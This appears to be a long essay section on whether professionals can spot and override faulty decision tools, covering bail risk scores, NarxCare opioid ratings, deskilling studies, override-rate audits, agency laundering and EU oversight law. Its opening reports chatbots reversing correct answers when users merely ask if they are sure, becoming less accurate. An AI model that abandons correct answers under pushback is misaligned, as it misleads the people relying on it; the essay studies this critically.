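When a model does back down, that isn't reliable evidence of an error either, because the objections contained no new facts. Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues (2024), in which models reversed their answers about 46 per cent of the time when a user asked whether they were sure, and became less accurate as a result. Models also differ widely in how often they back down. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent, so a judge who has learned how much weight to give one model's concessions can't assume the same weight suits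 another's.

The models responded to 49 per cent of objections to legal advice by referring the user to an outside authority, often a lawyer, which is not much use to a judge. Alnasser and colleagues studied the models' replies but not how they affected readers, so how often such replies mislead people is still unknown. A judge who doubts a draft would do better to check its claims against the file than to argue with the chatbot.

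### Uncertainty estimates, defeaters and reflection machines

A reliable probability for each output would be more useful than an explanation. A tool that reported 55 per cent confidence in its forecasts about newcomers would give the judge the number she needs. Buijsman and colleagues warn that estimating uncertainty is still a serious challenge, because researchers can make small changes to an input that cause a system to give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers look for such inputs on purpose, so these examples don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary files. Confidence figures that are right only on average may be a bigger problem in court. If a tool claimed 80 per cent confidence in every forecast, that figure would be correct on average across the 1,000 defendants but would still mislead the judge about every newcomer.

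A defeater gives a user reason to doubt a particular output, and it need not reveal anything about how the system works. Some defeaters cast doubt on the system's reliability in the present case, for instance by warning that the case is an outlier compared with the training data. Others are evidence for a different answer. Buijsman and colleagues call this second kind "undercutting", while Jovchevski and colleagues use the word for the first. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It uses records of every medication the patient has bought, which may include painkillers for a pet. A supporting program could highlight the prescriptions from a vet.

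If the bail judge follows her own view whenever such a warning appears, she gains only if the tool is right about fewer than 70 per cent of the flagged defendants. In the example, this means that at least 46 per cent of them must be newcomers. Since newcomers are only a tenth of all defendants, the warning has to be nearly eight times as likely to appear on a newcomer's file as on anyone else's. Many outlier warnings would not be this selective, because a defendant can be unusual in ways that do not affect the forecast. A warning need not be as selective if it only leads her to reread the file, and it can be less selective still if it names a fact she can check, such as a vet's prescription.

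Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that defeaters still lack empirical support. Jovchevski and colleagues add that too many could overload users, who might then ignore them or click through them as a formality. They leave finding the right number to further research in each field.

They also recommend reflection machines, programs that ask the user questions about an output. Pim Haselager and colleagues (2024) proposed these for doctors. The program might ask the doctor why the system made a recommendation, point out an inconsistency in the data or suggest a less likely diagnosis to consider.

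One objection is that users might defer to the reflection machine instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions and doesn't assert facts, so users have less to defer to. This reply is only partly convincing. A program that asks a judge whether she has considered the defendant's lack of a permanent address directs her attention to that fact and away from others, such as his job. A program that points out inconsistent data also makes a factual claim, which may be false.

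Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines don't suit decisions people must make in seconds, and that users may come to answer the machines' questions routinely. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions to prevent this. They cite research suggesting that such tools can strengthen users' critical abilities, but they report no trial that measured whether users then rejected more wrong outputs and kept the right ones. A judge with three minutes per case would probably answer even good questions mechanically.

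### Losing the skill to judge

Knowing where a tool is weak helps only a judge who does better there than the tool. If years of relying on it reduced her accuracy on newcomers from 70 to 55 per cent, she and the tool would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed about one, and her judgment would add nothing. *The Capability Transfer* explains how her accuracy could fall this way. When advice is usually right, deferring to it can be rational every time, but deferring removes the practice through which people become experts.

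The most widely discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 procedures they performed without AI in the three months afterwards.

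*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms of the study by Budzyń and colleagues. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Critics also find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per procedure or in the detection of advanced growths. This last criticism is weaker than the others, because a study of this size could easily miss a modest fall in a rarer finding.

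A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of procedures before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no real improvement between the first and last periods. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

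The two results conflict less than they seem to. All the Polish doctors were experienced, and their odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11 and 47 per cent, allowing for chance. For the experienced Norwegians, the change in the odds of finding a polyp could be anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. A fall of 11 to 24 per cent would fit both studies, although one counted adenomas and the other polyps. The Norwegian doctors also went back to working entirely without AI in the final phase, so they may have recovered a lost skill during it.

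Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors. In programming, however, *Brainrot* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin tested 52 novice software engineers and found that those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the assistant passively. The results may differ because the colonoscopy software points at something the trainee must then look at, whereas a coding assistant can do the work for her.

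Professionals in other fields report losing skill. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiation treatment describe getting worse at making plans by hand and at checking them after they began to use AI. Buijsman and colleagues cite similar reports from finance, along with a study in which auditors who mostly used a support system did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. They also mention doctors who lost confidence in their own diagnoses. A judge could lose confidence without losing skill, and she would then stop trying to correct the tool even though she still could.

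None of these measurements transfers directly to a bail court. Spotting a polyp depends mainly on perception, and the doctor can have a laboratory identify what she removes. A judge never learns whether a man she detained would have returned, so she may have developed less skill to lose. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a study that could establish whether a tool weakens skill in a given profession. Researchers would measure people's expertise before the tool arrived, track how much they practised the skill and relied on the tool, and later test them without it on tasks with known answers or planted errors. A court could do something similar with old files of released defendants whose later conduct is known.

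### Staying in practice

Buijsman and colleagues prefer to prevent the loss of skill by giving people their own task instead of having them correct a machine. They cite a study in which business consultants solved problems 23 per cent worse when an AI model wrote the first draft of their reports. In a Swedish breast screening study, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and patients went for further tests if either raised a concern. Together they found more cancers, and the radiologist kept reading scans as before.

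This rule works in screening because a false alarm leads to another test. A bail court that detained everyone whom either the judge or the tool considered risky would jail many more people. But the court could still adopt the independent reading used in screening by having the judge write down her own forecast before seeing the score. She would then practise forecasting on every case and still have the tool's advice. She would also create a record of how often she and the tool were each right about the people she released.

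That would take time, which the tool was usually supposed to save. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals and found that when people worked with AI in ways that preserved their understanding, they tended to leave more of the task unfinished. Where independent work isn't practical, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular training without the tool, of the kind pilots already do. They know of no results on whether such training helps people cope with an AI system's hidden failures. They accept that people can safely lose some skills, such as mental arithmetic, but calculators are much more reliable than AI systems, and their serious errors are easier to notice.

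### When a value is still one's own

A tool can also lead its user to fall short of her own values. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, adopts the philosopher David Brink's view that authenticity means acting on ideals that one reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time. Karlan's example is Hallie, a hiring manager who is committed to treating all applicants fairly. She uses a filtering algorithm to cut over 250 applications for a job to 15. She hires someone good, but such filters may reproduce or worsen human bias, so she has probably failed to live up to her commitment. Karlan distinguishes this from a loss of autonomy, since a person can freely choose to act against her own values.

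Hallie may not have been untrue to herself. If she sincerely believes the filter is fair, she is trying to act on her ideal but is mistaken about a fact. She needs a signal that the filter is failing, and would presumably stop using it if she got one.

Buijsman and colleagues object that accounts like this take a person's current values for granted. Suppose that after five years with the filter, Hallie no longer cares much about the applicants it rejects. She now acts on ideals she sincerely accepts, so by Brink's definition her decisions have become more authentic. Buijsman and colleagues think the history of a value matters too. They propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her most central commitments.

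Two experiments suggest that a biased AI system can influence people's judgement even after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify medical images with help from a biased system. After the researchers took the system away, these people still made more errors than those who had never used it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side on whether social media is good for society. Users tended to write in line with its bias and to express the same view in a survey afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

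Neither experiment shows a lasting change in anyone's values. The first measured mistakes about images, and the second measured an opinion soon after the writing task. Buijsman and colleagues postulate long-term drift on the basis of emerging evidence. The low rates of detection are still troubling, because users can't correct for a bias they don't notice.

The awareness condition is also hard to interpret. If a person must notice each change, almost nobody's values are authentic, since people absorb most of them from parents and colleagues without noticing. If she only has to be able to notice, almost any change meets the condition, because someone could always show her how she used to decide. Even when she notices, she will judge the change by values that the tool may already have altered, which is the same regress that arises in Frankfurt's account.

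A judge can partly solve this problem. Suppose a court shows her that she now detains defendants she would have released five years ago on the same facts. She can ask whether she has a reason for the change that the bail statute allows and that she could state in open court. She may have learned that such defendants miss more court dates than she used to think, in which case her beliefs have changed but her values may not have. If she can say only that high scores now alarm her, she has no such reason, however sincere her alarm. This test can identify a change she can't justify, though it doesn't establish which values are authentically hers.

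Buijsman and colleagues suggest two protections against drift. The first is "positive friction", pauses and prompts that make people reflect on what they value, though they say its effectiveness needs more study. The second is software that adapts to each user's values, so that the user doesn't have to adapt to the software. This would be a poor idea for a bail tool, though it might suit a writing assistant. Two defendants with identical records could receive different labels because their judges had different attitudes to risk, and each judge would receive a forecast that reflected her own attitude.

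## Real freedom to disagree with the tool

The bail judge who feared the newspapers read the clerk's note, saw that the score was wrong and detained the man anyway. She understood the tool well enough, but she thought it was too risky to act on that understanding. Accounts of autonomy therefore often require, as a second condition, that the official be really free to disagree.

Almost every decision-support system lets users override it, but an institution can make overriding difficult in practice. A court may require a written justification from a judge who departs from the score, but not from one who follows it. Its auditors may count her departures and raise them at her annual review. The override form may take twenty minutes when she has only three for the case. And if she releases a man the score rated as high risk and he commits a robbery, people will ask why she ignored the score,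 though they would be unlikely to ask why she followed it if she had.

Blame that falls only on mistaken overrides can lead even a conscientious judge to follow a tool she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she counts any wrong decision as a loss of 1 unit. Without blame, she would override whenever she thought the tool more likely wrong than right. Now add 2 units of blame for a mistaken override and none for a mistake made by following the tool. If p is the chance that the tool is wrong, her expected loss is p if she follows it and 3(1 − p) if she overrides it, so she overrides only when p is above 75 per cent. If filling in the form for an override adds another half unit, the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent, and she will follow a score that she is 85 per cent sure is wrong. If she expected the same blame for following a bad score as for a bad override, the threshold would drop to about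 58 per cent, even with the form.

### A prescribing score that doctors may ignore

NarxCare, American software that rates the risk of prescribing opioids to a patient, leaves every decision to the doctor. It analyses US state registries of prescriptions for controlled drugs and shows the doctor a handful of three-digit scores. According to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, 52 of the 54 American prescription monitoring programmes have adopted it.

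WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes Kathryn, a 32-year-old student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb. In July 2020 a hospital admitted her and gave her opioids through a drip. On the fourth day a staff member mentioned the high scores in her chart and told her the opioids would stop. The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

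Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation. She had two sick dogs, and their vets had prescribed opioids and sedatives under her name, so she seemed to be collecting drugs from many doctors. Appriss, the company that makes NarxCare and is now called Bamboo Health, told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score.

Nothing required her doctors to act on the score. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare ORS Overview* (2023) states that the program makes no clinical recommendations and that clinicians make all the decisions. But most states require doctors to consult the registry before prescribing, and doctors who don't can lose their licences. In some states the police can see the same records, often without a warrant. WIRED also reports that prosecutors can pursue doctors who prescribe more than their peers or who prescribe to patients deemed high risk. Sarah Wakeman, an addiction specialist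 who uses NarxCare herself, said prescribers were very frightened of being singled out.

A doctor who spots the vets' names in Kathryn's record would have as good a reason to discount the score as the judge with the clerk's note. But if the doctor prescribes and the patient overdoses, investigators will find that she saw a high score and disregarded it, whereas nobody will investigate if she refuses and the patient suffers at home. Refusing also carries risks for patients. Research cited by WIRED links stopping long-term opioids without an effective alternative to nearly three times the risk of overdose death, although doctors may be more likely to stop prescribing to patients who were already in danger.

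It is hard to say how much of this the score causes. Doctors feared prosecution for overprescribing anyway, and about 43 per cent of American clinics refuse new patients who need opioids, which they can do without looking at a score. In 2022 the Supreme Court made convictions harder, holding in *Ruan v. United States* that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that her prescribing was unauthorised. A doctor may still fear an investigation that ends without a conviction. The scores probably add to doctors' existing fear by recording a number that someone can later use against them.

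Pressure on doctors can also do good. *Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts* studied a Californian health system that added electronic prompts to help its doctors comply with a state law. Orders for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, rose substantially, and opioid prescribing fell. Prescribing became more cautious even for patients who did not meet the criteria for a prompt. The researchers suggest that doctors were put off by the extra steps and knew that the organisation was monitoring them, but they did not test these explanations separately.

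The Californian prompts at least served a rule that legislators had debated in public. The case for NarxCare's overdose score is much weaker. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* reported in 2023 that three studies of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan had found the score somewhat predictive, about as good as counting simple warning signs. Doctors were under pressure to follow the score, but the paper points out that nobody had evaluated it clinically, for instance by measuring whether using it reduced overdoses or deaths.

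### Two lists of what control requires

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner calls a system quasi-automated if the person in it only rubber-stamps the result. One of his examples is the software that border police use to pick out passengers to search, based on booking records and social media data. An officer can in theory ignore a lead, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely, partly because the police use searches to test and adjust the software, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. The EU's border agency also estimates that a guard has only 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Yet if the search was a mistake, the officer is personally liable and the software's developers are not. Wagner's evidence for what officers do is thin, since it comes from conversations with knowledgeable people and not from watching searches.

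Wagner proposes seven signs for detecting such cases, concerning time, qualifications, liability, support, adaptation, information and authority. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs the causal power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of her situation. She also needs the self-control to choose any course open to her and carry it out, and fitting intentions, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests.

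| | Wagner | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | She needs authority to change the decision | Causal power |
| Knowledge | She needs qualifications and all relevant information | Epistemic access |
| Time | Very little time suggests rubber-stamping | Too little can undermine epistemic access and even causal power |
| Strain of the work | She needs support, and the system should adapt to her | Exhaustion undermines self-control |
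| Motives | No criterion | Fitting intentions |
| Personal liability | Heavy liability suggests she is there to take the blame | No separate condition |
| Actual disagreement | She should disagree regularly | No requirement |

The row on motives shows a gap in Wagner's list. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. He could have ample time, good training and full authority, and he regularly disagrees with the software, so he would appear to meet Wagner's criteria for human agency very well. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and proposes that institutions set criteria for overseers' moral character as well as their competence. Such criteria might exclude the racist, but an institution that prefers agreement could cite the paper to justify hiring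 obedient people by describing them as conscientious.

Sterz and colleagues' account handles the frightened judge less well. They distinguish pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from options that are real but unattractive, and the judge has a real option because her override works. They recognise that a person who must report every override may leave a bad output alone because she doubts she could explain her decision. But they treat this as a way of acquiring unfitting intentions. They consider the other three conditions enough for moral responsibility, so the judge would be fully responsible for the detention, and the fault would lie in her motives.

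This is reasonable when she loses only twenty minutes to typing. If she risks her career, it is too hard on her and too easy on the court that made her choose. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they could say the same of causal power, which she has less of the more she must sacrifice to use it. Secure tenure protects judges against this kind of sacrifice, but few analysts or patrol officers have anything like it.

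The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt they knew less about the situation than people who had a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The experiment measured people's perceptions of their position, but an official who feels she can't change anything has little reason to open the file, so removing her power may in time remove her knowledge too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes from work psychology that overseers are more likely to want to do the job well if its designers make it satisfying and let them see that they contribute something.

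### Why override rates mislead

Under Wagner's last criterion, an official who very rarely disagrees with the tool probably lacks agency. Auditors find this kind of criterion attractive because software can count overrides automatically.

A low rate can be a bad sign. Suppose judges follow a tool in 95 per cent of cases and the tool errs in 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 decisions, the tool is wrong in 200 and the judges depart from it in 50. Even if every departure corrects an error, the judges go along with at least 150 errors, or 15 per cent of all decisions. They may do considerably worse than that:

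| Where the 50 overrides fall | Errors followed | Correct forecasts overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the tool's errors | 150 | 0 | 850 |
| At random | 190 | 40 | 770 |
| All on its correct forecasts | 200 | 50 | 750 |

The override rate is 5 per cent in every row. In two of the three, the judges make the tool's decisions worse.

Judges may have been free to disagree with the tool despite the 150 errors. Some will have reached the same wrong forecast on their own, and others will have had no evidence that would have made them doubt the score. Still, oversight caught at most a quarter of the tool's errors, and an institution that promises judges will catch them has to explain why the rest got through.

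If a tool errs in 2 per cent of cases and a judge overrides it in exactly those cases, she agrees with it 98 per cent of the time and makes no mistakes. By Wagner's last criterion, she is probably a rubber stamp. If her court told her to disagree more often, she could comply only by overriding correct advice.

A better test counts overrides of sound and faulty scores separately. A court could give each judge 200 closed files, 100 of them with a planted error such as another man's missed court dates. One judge might override 60 of the faulty scores and 5 of the sound ones, while another might override 33 of the faulty and 32 of the sound. Both have an override rate of 32.5 per cent, but only the first can tell faulty scores from sound ones. Even this test measures skill more than freedom, because nobody will blame a judge for what she does with a closed file. If she catches 60 planted errors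 in the test but lets similar ones pass in live cases, the court has good reason to examine what consequences she faces for overriding scores in those cases.

### Lost autonomy or domination

A judge who detains a man she would rather release knows what she thinks and why she isn't acting on it. She arguably still has the ability to govern herself, but somebody else can punish her for using it.

Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) say that a person is unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with her as he pleases, even if he never does. They call living under such uncontrolled power domination. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On the more common liberal view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) applies the idea of domination to AI systems.

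In a hypothetical courthouse, the chief judge can move any colleague to traffic court without giving a reason, and has let it be known that he likes low override rates. He has never moved anyone. On the liberal view, his colleagues are free to disagree with the tool because he has not interfered with them, but on the republican view they are not, because he could do so at will. The republican view seems to describe this courthouse better, since everyone there is watching for his reaction.

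In Maas's account, those who develop and deploy a system dominate the people who use it and the people it affects. She argues that this happens because developers and deployers make the decisions that shape the system, its opacity leaves gaps in accountability, and wider social structures strengthen their position and make it harder for others to challenge them. The tool itself does not dominate anyone, since it has no will to impose.

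In courts, it helps to distinguish a tool's developers from its deployers, because they have different powers over judges. The vendor can change what counts as "high risk" overnight, but it can't reassign a judge to traffic court. The chief judge can, though he may understand the model no better than the judge who uses it. Publishing the model would not limit his power to reassign judges, and judges with secure tenure would still be subject to the vendor's changes. With NarxCare, which scores patients' overdose risk, much of the power over doctors belongs to police and licensing boards, which did not build the software and don't treat patients.

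The idea of domination helps separate supervision an official should accept from pressure she shouldn't have to face. A judge has no right to jail people as she pleases, and nobody thinks an appeal court wrongs her by overturning her decisions. The appeal court must follow public rules and give reasons, and a higher court can often correct it, whereas the chief judge with the traffic court answers to nobody.

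Domination doesn't capture everything, though. A published rule that requires a written reason for every override, with a right of appeal against any reprimand, need not dominate anyone. It would still raise the threshold for overriding, because following the tool requires no reason. Domination and lost autonomy can also occur separately. A brave judge who overrides the tool while the chief judge watches is dominated but still decides for herself, while a judge with complete security who believes whatever the screen shows is not dominated but may have lost her autonomy. The frightened judge gives in because of domination or one-sided blame, and subordination describes the result.

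Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises work on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional rather than the person she decides about. The republican view connects the two, because anyone who controls the judge without answering for it also controls, through her, whether the defendant is detained.

### Agency laundering

An institution can also use a tool to avoid answering for its own choices. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but to avoid a row she appoints a committee of people she knows will abolish it. When colleagues protest, she tells them the committee decided.

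They define the practice by five conditions. Someone launders her agency if:

1. she is morally responsible for some area
2. she gives another person, process or thing a causal role in it
3. she credits that person, process or thing with qualities such as neutrality or reliability
4. she thereby obscures how far she is herself the cause of what happens
5. as a result, she fails to account adequately for events she is responsible for

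The last condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department appoints a committee because she believes in democratic government, she owes her colleagues an explanation for appointing it but not for its decision, even if she can guess how it will vote.

Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to schools in Houston, which used a scoring system called EVAAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but a pupil's progress differs from the teacher's contribution to it. In 2014 the American Statistical Association reported that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on pupils' test scores. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district gave dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs. Laundering of this kind differs from secrecy, which would have left the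 teachers with no explanation rather than a misleading one.

A person, like an algorithm, can be used to deflect blame. Rubel and colleagues mention Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", for a person who absorbs the blame for a system much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. NarxCare seems to make it easy to launder responsibility both through doctors and through the database. The company can say that doctors decide, and the states can say that they only require doctors to look at the database, while Kathryn's gynaecologist, who did decide, pointed to the database.

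The doctor's formal freedom also has legal value to the company. In 2023 an advocacy group, the Center for U.S. Policy, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, to have NarxCare withdrawn as a misbranded device. According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), the company replied that the program is exempt from regulation because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps providers decide. Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports that the FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds, so it never ruled on the company's argument.

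The statute exempts some decision-support software if it meets several conditions, including that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes no fundamental change in approach. If a company's software is exempt because doctors judge its recommendations for themselves, it seems fair to ask the company to show that doctors are able to do so.

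Whether anyone has laundered agency in this case depends on the fifth condition. The company has described the scores inconsistently. Its promotional material mentioned medical records and criminal justice data as possible inputs, while a spokesperson told WIRED that the scores use only the state registries. That is a poor account of something the company is responsible for. This doesn't show that anybody set up the arrangement to escape blame, but Rubel and colleagues think their definition may cover people who launder agency unintentionally.

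### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and rest *solely* on automated processing. Wagner warned in 2019 that companies could evade such rules by adding a person to rubber-stamp the decisions. For example, a loan refusal might seem to fall outside the article because a bank clerk clicked "refuse".

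In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If Article 22 did not apply to the agency, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency denied making a decision.

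The ruling concerns where a decision is made, not whether a clerk has lost her autonomy, so how often people follow a score is good evidence. A bank may have excellent reasons for refusing nearly everyone with a low score, and its clerks may all be thoughtful, but the score still determines the outcome.

The ruling offers limited help in a criminal court. A separate EU directive with a similar restriction governs data that police and courts use in criminal cases, so the ruling applies to bail only by analogy. Where Article 22 allows automated decisions based on contract or consent, the safeguards include a right to human intervention. A person who complains that the human in his case was a formality may therefore get a review by another human who sees the same score. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the aims behind this right, from accuracy to dignity, and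 concludes that it has achieved none of them. He wants the law to foster human agency through further mechanisms, because putting a person in the loop isn't enough.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

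Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in these articles, but little direct equivalent of the fourth, fitting intentions. They also note that Article 14's list mentions a system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. The bail judge's score, for example, was wrong because of its input.

A court could satisfy Article 14 by giving judges a working override button and still reprimand every judge who uses it. A lawyer might reasonably argue that such a judge lacks the "authority" and "support" that Article 26 demands, but the wording doesn't clearly require that reading.

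These duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include many in policing and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes systems used only for national security.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

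Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents and found many that call for human discretion over algorithms, although there is little evidence that people can supply the oversight these policies expect. People miss errors and override good outputs. Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable, because an agency that can't defend the tool on its merits can say that a person always makes the final decision.

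The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a process does not ensure better outcomes, and that institutions should not use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, for example, found that child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when a fault had made it wrong. They also cite designs that combine people and software successfully. In one, the software produces a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. The software decides if the set contains only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate on some tasks.

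That design works by taking away some of the user's freedom to disagree, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who values that freedom. In a bail court, the software would offer "will appear", "will not appear" or both, and the judge would have a choice only when it offered both. If the sets were guaranteed to include the right answer 90 per cent of the time, up to one in ten could omit it, and the judge could not restore it. A court might accept that risk when scheduling hearings, but could hardly accept it when deciding whether to jail someone.

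The replies answer Green's claim that people are bad at oversight better than his claim that oversight makes bad tools look respectable. A rule requiring oversight can make a bad tool look respectable even if some overseers are good, because the agency benefits from the rule without having to show that its own overseers are good. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that people can oversee a tool before relying on them to do so. Sterz and colleagues' conditions would help an agency design a test to produce that evidence, so their position is closer to Green's than it seems.

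Trials might show that oversight helps only a little. Suppose a tool errs in 200 cases out of 1,000, and judges correct 40 of those errors but wrongly override 30 correct forecasts. Oversight then reduces the errors from 200 to 190. The court can say that its judges improve on the tool, but it still has to defend a procedure that is wrong 19 per cent of the time, and a judge's involvement does not justify that error rate.

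### Answering for accuracy

Experiments suggest that removing all blame would be a mistake, even if one-sided blame makes officials follow a tool. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors due to automation bias.

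Professional pilots reacted differently when Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested them in 1998. Holding them accountable from outside made no difference, perhaps because experienced professionals are so used to answering for their work that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Pilots who reported that they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may simply have been more careful people, so the finding doesn't show how an employer could produce the feeling.

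People's freedom to disagree with a tool depends on what they have to answer for. A judge who must answer for the accuracy of her decisions has a reason to check the score, whether or not she ends up following it. If she has to answer only for departing from the score, she has a reason not to check it, because she might find something that obliges her to depart.

Accuracy is hard to use as a standard in a bail court, however, because only mistaken releases come to light. A court that scored its judges on known mistakes would encourage them to detain more people, with or without a risk tool. Doctors face a similar imbalance because an overdose leaves a record but untreated pain often doesn't.

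A court can correct for this by asking judges for reasons instead of results. It could pick one case in ten at random and require the judge to explain her decision in writing, whether or not she followed the score. She couldn't then avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the tool. In the earlier calculation, this would remove the extra half unit that the form added to the burden of overriding and lower the threshold from 87.5 to 75 per cent. The rest of the imbalance comes from press coverage, and no court rule can make newspapers report on people who were detained unnecessarily.

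## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American judges have worked with risk scores for more than twenty years, so their courts offer some of the best evidence on whether officials can tell when a tool fails and are free to depart from its advice. A risk score ranks a person by how often people with similar records went on to miss a court date, commit another offence or get arrested again. Developers usually work out which characteristics of past defendants correlated with the outcome and give each one a weight. The software then adds up the weights that apply to a new defendant.

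### What the judge sees

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on judges and risk tools. They report that machine learning is still rare and that most tools in use apply traditional statistics, typically to a few facts such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, has nine factors. Its developers seem to have rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier, so a judge could check the sum on paper.

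COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe (now Equivant) developed for prison and probation services, draws on the criminal file and an interview. According to Rubel and colleagues, its inputs include housing, substance abuse, friends with criminal records and age at first arrest. The judge sees three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, showing the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence. Northpointe's summary was "big bars, bad—little bars, good". The company treats the weights given to the inputs as a trade secret. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the calculation found something close to a simple weighted sum, so the main obstacle to a judge understanding it is commercial secrecy.

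Researchers often measure risk assessment tools by the "area under the curve", or AUC. Suppose we pick at random one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave the higher score to the one who reoffended, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 puts about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

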